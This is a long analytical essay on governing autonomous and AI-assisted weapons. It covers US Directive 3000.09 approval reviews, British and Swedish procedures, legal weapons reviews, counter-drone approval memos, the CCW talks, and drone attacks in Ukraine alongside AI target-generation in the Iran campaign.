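The usual reply to the ICRC is that artillery and soldiers are unpredictable too, which is true, and the ICRC itself accepts that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree. But artillery errors cluster around a point that the gunner chose and whose surroundings he can check. If half of a gun's shells land within 200 metres of the aiming point and the scatter follows the usual bell curve, only about one in 500 will land more than 600 metres away. When the drone misclassifies a bus, it hits the bus precisely, and the bus may be anywhere in the search area. Boulanin and colleagues make the same contrast, noting that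 the user of an ordinary weapon picks the target, the time and the place, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the fog of war. Shrinking the drone's search area to a few hundred metres removes most of the difference, as with the anti-tank shell discussed in Geneva.

Comparing machines with soldiers is harder, since no commander can say exactly what a frightened patrol will do. But an officer can ask soldiers why they fired, and soldiers can stop when they notice that a situation makes no sense. Scharre describes machines as brittle, meaning that they may outperform people in normal conditions and then fail badly outside them. Complex autonomous systems may behave predictably under most conditions, but nobody can be sure where those conditions end. Scharre calls it a misunderstanding to describe such systems as simply unpredictable.

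If that is right, a weapon's unpredictability usually depends on where and for how long it is used, so a ban on certain designs will address only part of the problem. A ban does suit weapons that change their own targeting while in use, because their earlier tests would not reliably predict their behaviour even if the area and duration of use were limited. For other weapons, binding limits on use would do more. The ICRC wants these limits too, but they attract less attention than the ban.

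Russia rejects both. In September 2026 its delegate told states preparing the review conference that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The people in the search area are often another state's civilians, who have no say in how careful the state using the weapon is, though that state may know its own weapons best.

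An August 2026 draft of the agreed elements required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC (2026) supported it. The chair said the version that states adopted in September requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of such weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it did not name them.

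### Unpredictable to the enemy

Making a system's behaviour predictable to its commander can also make it predictable to the enemy, which gives commanders a reason to value surprise. A drone that always approaches from the west at the same height is easy to shoot down, and an enemy who captures one can use its fixed rules to work out how to deceive it.

Much of this conflict disappears if the random part of the drone's behaviour doesn't affect who might be hurt. Suppose the staff approves six routes to the same target, all over empty fields, and the software picks one at random after launch. The enemy has one chance in six of guessing which one. The captain doesn't know the route either, but has checked all six and would accept any of them.

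Random timing needs more care. If the drone may strike at any moment in an eight-hour window, the staff has to judge the target's surroundings for all eight hours, and by the earlier figures four times as many civilian vehicles pass through as in a half-hour window. Random choice of targets is worse still, because the captain would have to check every object on the list as though the drone were certain to attack it. A commander who wants to vary the targets can change the list between launches.

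## Getting approval to field a system

The brigade can shrink the drone's search area and shorten its flight, but officials and lawyers far from the front approve its weapons. Most countries publish little about how they do this. The United States publishes more than most, so this example assumes the brigade is American. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

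### What the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does, and includes weapons whose operator can watch and override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group". That term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The brigade's drone is therefore semi-autonomous while it finishes an attack on a vehicle the pilot has marked, and autonomous when it searches for anything that looks armoured.

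Homing weapons that lock on after launch make this boundary less clear. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the probability that only the selected target is in view when the sensor switches on. So a pilot could send the drone to the spot where a scout last saw a certain tank and leave the software to find it there. Suppose there is one civilian look-alike for every two square kilometres, as in the earlier example. A camera that sees a circle 200 metres across will have a look-alike in view about 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas a search box of four square kilometres will contain two on average. The directive gives no figure for how likely a mix-up may be before the weapon counts as autonomous.

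The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A drone that a pilot steers to impact over a fibre-optic cable probably falls outside it too. So does software that is not part of a weapon, such as a headquarters tool that proposes targets. Such a tool may influence far more attacks than one type of drone, yet the directive does not require a senior official to approve it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system would require a new definition.

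### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 American diplomats told the CCW's experts that the word is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop. A commander who carefully chose the area, the time and the type of target could meet the standard without seeing the vehicle the drone destroys. This flexibility is useful to a force with weapons as different as rifles and rocket defences, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

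Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes one as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It also reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The official may have been describing present practice and the doctrine may describe a possible future, but the 2023 directive already allows for both.

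Its more exact design rules require an interface that makes clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, shows the system's status, and gives trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such an interface might have helped the headquarters that ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, apparently unaware that they would fire.

A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. The drone can't reach an operator while it is jammed, so it must end the attack. If it keeps searching five minutes past its time limit, it violates the directive, however good its recognition software is.

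### Tests and two senior reviews

Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, decoys, human error and cyberattack as well as malfunctions, so a manufacturer can't exclude flights lost to jamming from its failure count. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a drone that never attacks would not qualify. The directive sets no numerical limit, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

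These duties apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, and whether or not the Pentagon's test office oversees it. The office's staff feared that the services would use the faster route to avoid tests, and the duties formally address that concern. But where there is no outside oversight, thorough testing still depends on the services themselves.

An autonomous weapon outside a few exempt categories also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

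| What they verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, interface and training make it possible |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, someone is monitoring for changes, and developers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
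| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The early review matters because changes are still cheap. If the officials dislike what the drone does when its link fails, engineers can change the design. By the second review, the Pentagon may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and the officials will be under pressure to accept that behavior and restrict the drone's use instead.

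Fielding means placing a weapon, including a prototype, in operational use, so a unit that takes ten drones into combat as an experiment must still go through the review. None of the officials who sign the approval is a tester. The test office has a representative in the working group that supports the reviewers, but since 2025 it has had far fewer people to prepare its advice.

### Exemptions and the waiver

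Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment ("materiel") as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

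They still need testing and legal review, and the programme must document why it claims the exemption.

Exempting base defence is reasonable for the same reasons that rocket defence is workable with a supervisor. But the Pentagon counts aircraft as "materiel", and aircraft may have people in them. Patriot, which killed three allied and American aircrew in 2003, would probably be exempt under the present rules. The exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, and the Patriot crews used theirs as intended but misidentified their targets.

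In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. A brigade losing drones every day to jamming would have a strong case. Only the officials who would otherwise conduct the reviews can request a waiver, so a service that wants one must first persuade one of them. A waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements to design for human judgement, test the weapon and review its legality. The directive does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it.

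### One drone in seven versions

A small change to the target or to the operator's role can move the same drone from one category to another.

| Version of the drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers it to impact over a cable | Probably a manually guided munition, outside the directive | No |
| Pilot marks a vehicle, and the drone finishes the attack if the link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
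| Commander selects one column of tanks, and the drone attacks one of them | Semi-autonomous, with a specific target group | No |
| Drone searches a box for "armoured vehicles" | Autonomous | Twice |
| As above, but a pilot watches and can veto | Operator-supervised, but attacking rather than defending | Twice |
| Drone guards a base against incoming drones, with a supervisor | Operator-supervised defence against equipment | No |
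| Same drone guards the base against infantry | Operator-supervised, but with people as targets | Twice |

Suppose the manufacturer offers the search mode as a backup to the marked-target mode. The army asks the working group whether the drone needs senior review. It does, because weapons with both modes need approval, even if crews would rarely use the search mode. At the first review the officials see a design limited to four square kilometres and half an hour, after which the drone lands and disarms. They ask how the drone will tell a tractor from a gun carrier, and the army changes its test plan. Eighteen months later the officials see the test results at the second review and approve the drone for use against tanks and self-propelled guns over open farmland.

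In spring the enemy switches to pickup trucks, and the brigade wants to add them to the target list. The change would take a minute on a laptop, but pickups are a different target set, and telling military pickups from civilian ones is much harder than the task the officials approved. The drone therefore needs both reviews again before its software may search for pickups. No field commander, not even the four-star officer who runs the theatre, may use or modify the drone that way without specific approval. Meanwhile, the pilots can probably attack pickups that they mark themselves.

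A change in the operator's situation can have the same effect without any change to the software. The directive describes an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. In the earlier rocket-defence example, the interceptor launched two seconds before the operator could recognise an error. On a strict reading of the directive, that system was never operator-supervised and does not qualify for the exemption, though a programme office would be tempted to claim it by citing the veto button.

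### Has the text changed?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there has been no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide.

The president's order has two aims that may conflict. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial AI for military use. Small Wars Journal reports that it should also ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. If the drafters treat senior review as an unnecessary barrier, they will remove the stage where someone outside the programme checks whether a weapon respects the chain of command.

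Smaller changes may be worth making. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published in the law and policy journal *Just Security*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. An update could, for example, specify how much searching a "fire and forget" weapon may do.

### Britain and Sweden

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover all military AI, including software that only advises a headquarters, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. In Sweden, whose engineers supplied the software for the drone on the snowy range, a standing delegation reviews weapons projects against international law.

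| | Who signs | What evidence | What is refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials, twice | Realistic tests, legal review, proof that people can exercise judgement | No class of weapon outright; a non-exempt autonomous weapon without approval or a waiver |
| Britain | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each defence organisation, with the riskiest projects going higher | Assessment of ethical risk through the system's life, plus the usual safety and legal reviews | Under a 2022 policy, weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" |
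| Sweden | A delegation with legal, military, medical and technical members | A description of the weapon from the authority that wants it | Projects that fall short: the delegation urges a redesign, an alternative or limits on use |

Britain rules out a class of weapon, but its term "context-appropriate" is nearly as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate". The Swedish procedure has the advantage that someone other than the authority seeking the weapon judges it. France's five guarantees came from an ethics committee, which can only advise the officials who sign the approval.

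### The weapons review, and software that changes

All three countries have lawyers review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

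In a legal review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For an artillery shell, the answers may hold for decades. The review can't determine whether a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time. No international body checks the reviews. Each state judges its own weapons and may keep the result secret, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

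Even findings about the weapon itself may stop being true when its software changes. Suppose a drone attacks when its recogniser's confidence score exceeds 0.9, and tests show that at this threshold it accepts as targets 80 per cent of tanks and 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. An engineer then lowers the threshold to 0.7, and it accepts 90 per cent of tanks and 4 per cent of civilian vehicles. The recogniser is the same, so a legal opinion on "version 3.2" would still appear to cover the drone, even though it will make four times as many false matches.

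Repeating every review after every update is impractical. If legal review added 10 days to the 15 days of test flights in the earlier example, a drone updated monthly would spend 25 days of each month waiting. Directive 3000.09 requires new senior reviews of a modified weapon only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those approved. If every monthly update met that test, senior officials would have 24 reviews a year for one drone. Updates that each fell short of it could still add up, after two years, to a very different weapon covered by a single approval.

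Approving a range of conditions is more practical than approving a single software version. The legal opinion would list the targets, terrain, settings and maximum error rate it covers. Developers could release an update without another legal review if independent testers, using both old pictures and recent ones from the area of operations, found that it stayed within those limits. A new target type, a lower threshold or a move from farmland to a town would require another review. This approach doesn't work for a weapon that learns in the field, because its behavior could move outside the approved range between tests.

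### How the rules work in practice

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its directive. A statement it gave Breaking Defense early in 2023 suggested that no weapon had needed senior review in the ten years since the rule came into force. Either no proposed weapon had been both lethal and autonomous enough to require it, or some had received waivers. Later statements were vaguer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss particular weapons when asked repeatedly that year how the revised rules were working. The department could publish how many reviews, refusals and waivers there were each year without naming the weapons, which it may have good reasons to keep secret.

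More is known about the department's wider rules for AI because of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for "responsible AI", and in 2022 it listed 64 tasks for putting them into practice. The office in charge had recorded 378 AI uses by February 2026, but the true total is probably higher. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each, including tools that recognise targets and support battlefield decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report the results.

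| Subject | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks of use in operations | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements that matched the tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance, or begun to |

The six offices that found risks probably assessed their projects better, since any targeting tool has some. The four that found none are more worrying, although a few projects were at an early stage. The three "don't know" answers matter most for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before fielding, and an official who doesn't know whether one will exist can't yet show that the requirement is met.

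GAO warned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are. Even if it had picked them at random, three out of ten would fit a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The survey ran in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's "AI-first" memo ordered the department to speed up.

The department had also fallen behind on its own plan, with 29 of the 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts, leaving one person for every 126 recorded uses of AI, and officials did not expect to hire more during a reorganisation. The council where parts of the department compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

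Under Directive 3000.09, reviewers must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with that half-finished plan. For software outside the directive, the tenets are most of the guidance there is, and Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, told NPR that they come from a memo, "not a department instruction". The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

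### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat another service's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

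Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The memo tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected copy omits a sentence about coordinating a fielding review. A footnote suggests that the drafters only wanted to remove references to a particular legal post, so the omission may not mean that the review has been dropped.

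The case for the memo is strong where drones are already attacking. Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a base without defences remains in danger while officials complete paperwork. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the task force rejected slow bureaucracy at a time when the threat moves quickly. Approval processes tend to ignore the harm caused by delay, because people blame officials for approving a faulty weapon but seldom for delaying a good one. A ban on repeating the same safety review is therefore hard to fault.

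Whether a base should wait for a new weapon to be tested can depend on how often it is attacked. Suppose each drone attack on a base kills 0.2 people on average, and a new gun would halve that. With two attacks a month, a month's delay would lead to 0.2 more deaths on average (2 × 0.2 × 0.5). Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the gun has a fault that will bring down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, and that a month of testing would find it. Skipping the tests would then lead to 0.5 deaths on average, so the base should wait. With ten attacks a month, the delay would lead to one more death on average, so the base should use the gun at once. At five attacks a month, the expected deaths from the two choices are equal.

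A commander needs to weigh the risk of approving a system against the risk of refusing it, but the memo's paperwork emphasises the second. An official who refuses must explain why in writing, and the refusal is recorded as a risk. The published accounts mention no similar record of the risk of approval. This gives a lawyer with ten days to decide and an unresolved doubt an incentive to approve.

Critics fear that the same attitude will spread to weapons that attack. The Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revised Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. In September three other senators wrote that recent events suggested that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University disputes that rapid adoption and governance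 are opposed, telling Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The West Point cadets lend this some support, since they were more willing to follow an AI that they believed was thoroughly tested.

The argument for fast approval is strongest for counter-drone weapons, because their targets usually have nobody in them, though most of these weapons fall into exempt categories anyway. It is much weaker for the brigade's searching drone, whose mistakes kill people on the ground. People also die when that drone is delayed, but the brigade can use the marked-target version while it waits.

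### What Congress may write into law

A secretary of defense can rewrite a directive, but not a statute. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would keep the existing review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and add some detail to it. Weapons would have to:

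- allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control
- give the people in charge adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

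Whether the brigade's drone complies depends largely on how lawyers would read the supervision clause. If the clause requires a weapon to allow supervision throughout an attack, it rules out a drone that searches after its link fails. If supervision is only necessary while the link holds, and an automatic time limit counts as a way to end the attack, the drone could comply. The record-keeping rule would help investigators in either case, but only if the record survives the explosion, so the drone would have to transmit its data or the army would have to reconstruct them.

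The bill would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, a job the office could hardly do at its present size. The same bill would set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would let the command judge the drones it wants to field.

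In October it was unclear whether the final bill would keep the provision for this command. In December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about the command in the House. The Pentagon is proceeding without waiting for Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and notes that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

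### What states agreed in Geneva

International law adds no approval procedure beyond the weapons review. The CCW's experts have worked for years on a text that might change this. The current draft is the set of elements they adopted in September 2026, which the chair says requires people to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase was a compromise, because the United States has long preferred "judgment" and many other states want "control". A state can claim to have exercised judgement at launch, while control suggests that someone can still act afterwards.

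The brigade's searching drone could probably meet the September text if it searched a small enough area for a short enough time that the staff could foresee the effects. It would have more trouble meeting a rule that required control throughout the attack. Neither draft specifies who must approve a weapon or what error rate is too high.

The November 2026 review conference extended the experts' work by two years without settling whether the result will be binding. Russia, which rejected further restrictions in September, has been the clearest opponent of binding rules. India has called a treaty premature. In late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution that urged the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. Austria and well over a hundred other states want a treaty.

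The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a protocol. Even if the experts succeed, the protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only states that accept it. The countries buying the most autonomous weapons could stay outside, and their own directives would then remain the main check on what their brigades receive.

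## Using the system under command and accounting for the result

In the earlier example, senior officials approved the brigade's drone to search for tanks and self-propelled guns over open farmland, in an area of four square kilometres, for half an hour at a time. Within those limits, a captain still has to decide whether to launch the drone over particular fields on a particular morning. The captain must record the decision so that the crew can follow it and an investigator can read it afterwards.

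### The order for one morning

An order for a single use might look like this.

| Item | What the captain writes |
|---|---|
| Target | Tanks and self-propelled guns, no other vehicle |
| Area | Two kilometres by two, north of the canal, leaving out 300 metres around the farmhouse |
| Time | 05:10 to 05:40, then land and disarm |
| Number | Two drones with one warhead each |
| Condition for launch | A scout drone has looked at the whole box in the last ten minutes and seen no civilians |
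| If the link fails | Keep searching until 05:40; if navigation fails too, land and disarm at once |
| Who may stop it | Anyone in the crew; only the captain may resume |
| Record | This order, the software version and settings, the scout's footage, all video received |

The captain may set tighter limits than the officials did. A circle of 300 metres around the farmhouse takes up about 7 per cent of the box, but tractors are often parked in farmyards. If half the civilian look-alikes in the box are inside that circle, excluding it halves the expected number of false matches, from 0.05 to 0.025.

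A tired officer is more likely to copy the line about the link from yesterday's order than any other line. The captain can write "keep searching" here because, by Miller's test, the mission would be lawful without supervision. For a search beside a village, the captain should write "return" or have a pilot mark each vehicle.

If everyone can stop the drone, a private who notices a tractor on the video can do so without finding the captain first. But this works only while the link holds. If the link is lost, the time limit has to stop the drone.

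The crew also needs a page on how the drone fails. It should name mistakes from the test record, such as mistaking a tractor with a raised loader for a gun, because a general warning that software can err gives a pilot nothing to look for. It should also list what the software does not check. Someone has to rewrite the page after each software update.

### Ninety seconds in a targeting cell

Headquarters that approve targets proposed by software need similar routines, and few have published any. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, offers five drafts. It starts from a scene in which a recommendation reaches an Australian commander at 02:47. An ally's model produced it with a confidence of 0.94, and an allied staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty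 to advise. The commander makes up a procedure on the spot and approves a strike that goes as planned, but thinks about it for six months. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles without defining a standard for that moment, so the article invites units to write their own:

- **Call and response.** The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and a flag for where the data came from. The commander repeats each one before authorising.
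- **Bias flag.** Staff tag a recommendation if an ally supplied it, if nobody knows the source of the training data or if developers have recently updated the model. The tag does not stop the strike, but it requires more paperwork and can trigger a review.
- **Second pair of eyes.** Above a set level of expected civilian harm, or for an ally's recommendation, a second officer must agree.
- **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
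- **Review record.** After the strike, the unit files the model, its confidence, the evidence that staff checked and any flags, and passes the record up so that doctrine can change.

These are sensible drafts, but they probably don't fit in the ninety seconds. If the call and response takes 15 seconds, the second officer 30 and the five legal questions 10 seconds each, the total is 95. In the scene, the legal officer has only six seconds per question. Units could mostly settle two of the questions, on the source of the data and which rules of engagement apply, at the start of the shift. That would leave ten seconds for each of the other three.

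Reading out the confidence score early is another weak point. A score of 0.94 does not mean a 94 per cent chance of being right, as the overconfident American missile detector showed. A commander who hears the score first may listen less carefully to the news that the model changed last week, so the operator should report the change before the score.

The question about ten more seconds is the best of the drafts because it makes someone say a doubt aloud. The bias flag is too weak. Letting the strike continue with extra paperwork is reasonable for a mobile rocket launcher, which may be gone in two minutes, but a flag on a building could delay the strike, since the building will still be there tomorrow.

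### What is left to examine

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that when a drone attacks without a link to its operator, there may be no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The brigade can still keep a record of everything it knew before launch and send another drone to film the result.

The film will often not show what happened. Suppose that after 40 launches the staff can confirm 22 attacks on the right kind of vehicle and one on a wrong object, but cannot tell what happened in the other 17. The share of wrong attacks then lies anywhere between 2.5 and 45 per cent. Counting only the confirmed cases would give about 4 per cent (1 ÷ 23), which sounds far more precise than it is. The staff should report the number of unknown cases separately, and a high number is a reason to keep the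 drone away from places where people live.

The record can also show that a test result no longer applies. If a drone's true error rate is 1 in 100 launches, the chance of two or more wrong attacks in 40 launches is only about 6 per cent. Two wrong attacks are therefore good reason for the brigade to ground the drone until testers have examined it. Staff should start asking questions after the first, since a commander must find out why it happened.

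### Two attacks in Ukraine

The two attacks without human approval mentioned earlier show how much an order can leave to the machine. The older one became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. In a test two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them, according to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026).

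Some reports describe these drones as cut off from their operators, which suggests jamming. But AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy describing a deliberate choice: "There is no connection to the drone at all."

In the other case, on 6 July, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. People had programmed it to fly to that station, and it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself, according to Kramer (2026) in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

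| | Ukrainian test, about mid-2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whatever the drones found | People chose the petrol station; the drone picked the object |
| Area | A stretch of the front; nobody has reported its edges | One petrol station and its surroundings |
| Time | No limit reported | Fixed roughly by the launch |
| Source of the account | A developer who was not there | Wreckage, code, and Ukrainian officials and experts |

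In the Ukrainian test, people set the mission, but so broadly that the drones could hardly depart from it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they met. They may have been perfectly subordinate, in that they never set themselves a new task, but the order was at fault. Even on a strip of front with no civilians, it covered wounded soldiers, medics and anyone trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects.

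The evidence for the test is thin. Nobody saw the attacks, so the unit sent piloted drones afterwards and inferred the results from what lay on the ground, in a sector where other weapons were presumably firing too. Small Wars Journal reports two dead soldiers, while OKO.press reports several soldiers and a truck. The Ukrainian defence and foreign ministries did not answer OKO.press's questions. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial, which could explain why CSIS, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), still found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield this year. The unit could not have verified his boast that everything in the area would be dead.

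The Zaporizhzhia evidence is better. The group of about six drones had no antennas and transmitted no radio signal, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The Nvidia computer was a Jetson Orin, from the same family as the computer in the Swedish drone on the snowy range. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the kinds of target it had learned to recognise. However, the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the same series of attacks, not from the one that killed the three people. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that also had no equipment for operator control and selected its own targets.

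Here the chain of command decided far more than in the Ukrainian test, but civilians still died. Whoever sent a weapon to a petrol station in a city is accountable for that choice, whatever the software did in the last few seconds. A fuel depot can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the attacker must first establish that it does and then weigh the harm to people nearby. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres.

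The drone hit a wall on its way to the station. A drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates might have done the same, so the deaths are weak evidence of how well software picks targets. But because the drone had no link to an operator, nobody on the Russian side could see the people who ran across its path or turn it away.

### A thousand targets in a day

Software that only proposes targets can affect many more attacks than a group of drones can. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

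The Maven Smart System was central to this. Made by the American company Palantir, it grew out of a project that flagged objects in drone video. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes before this campaign, officials involved in a later inquiry told reporters for the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times.

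Careful review would have been feasible even at this pace. If one person spends 30 minutes on each target, 1,000 targets take 500 reviewer-hours. Over 24 hours, that requires about 21 reviewers at any time, or 63 people in three eight-hour shifts. Having two people review each target independently would require 126 analysts, which a force able to fly B-2 bombers over Iran can supply.

The first day had the most targets. Centcom counted more than 1,250 after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day brought perhaps a quarter as many as the first. By 28 March the total was over 11,000, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That averages about 380 a day, which requires eight reviewers working at a time.

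Staffs choose most of the buildings and air defence sites to be struck on the first day long in advance, which makes review easier. Ten people could do the 500 hours of review in one 50-hour week. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm used to have ten members, but by the time of the war it had one, who would have needed ten weeks. Half an hour may be too short to review a difficult site, but it is enough to open a recent satellite picture.

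Reviewers can check some targets more closely than others. A transmitting radar can be identified from its current signal, but an entry that describes a building as a headquarters may rest on a note an analyst wrote ten years ago. If only 1 per cent of 1,000 such entries are out of date in a way that matters, the list contains ten wrong buildings, and software that sorts the entries faster will not remove them.

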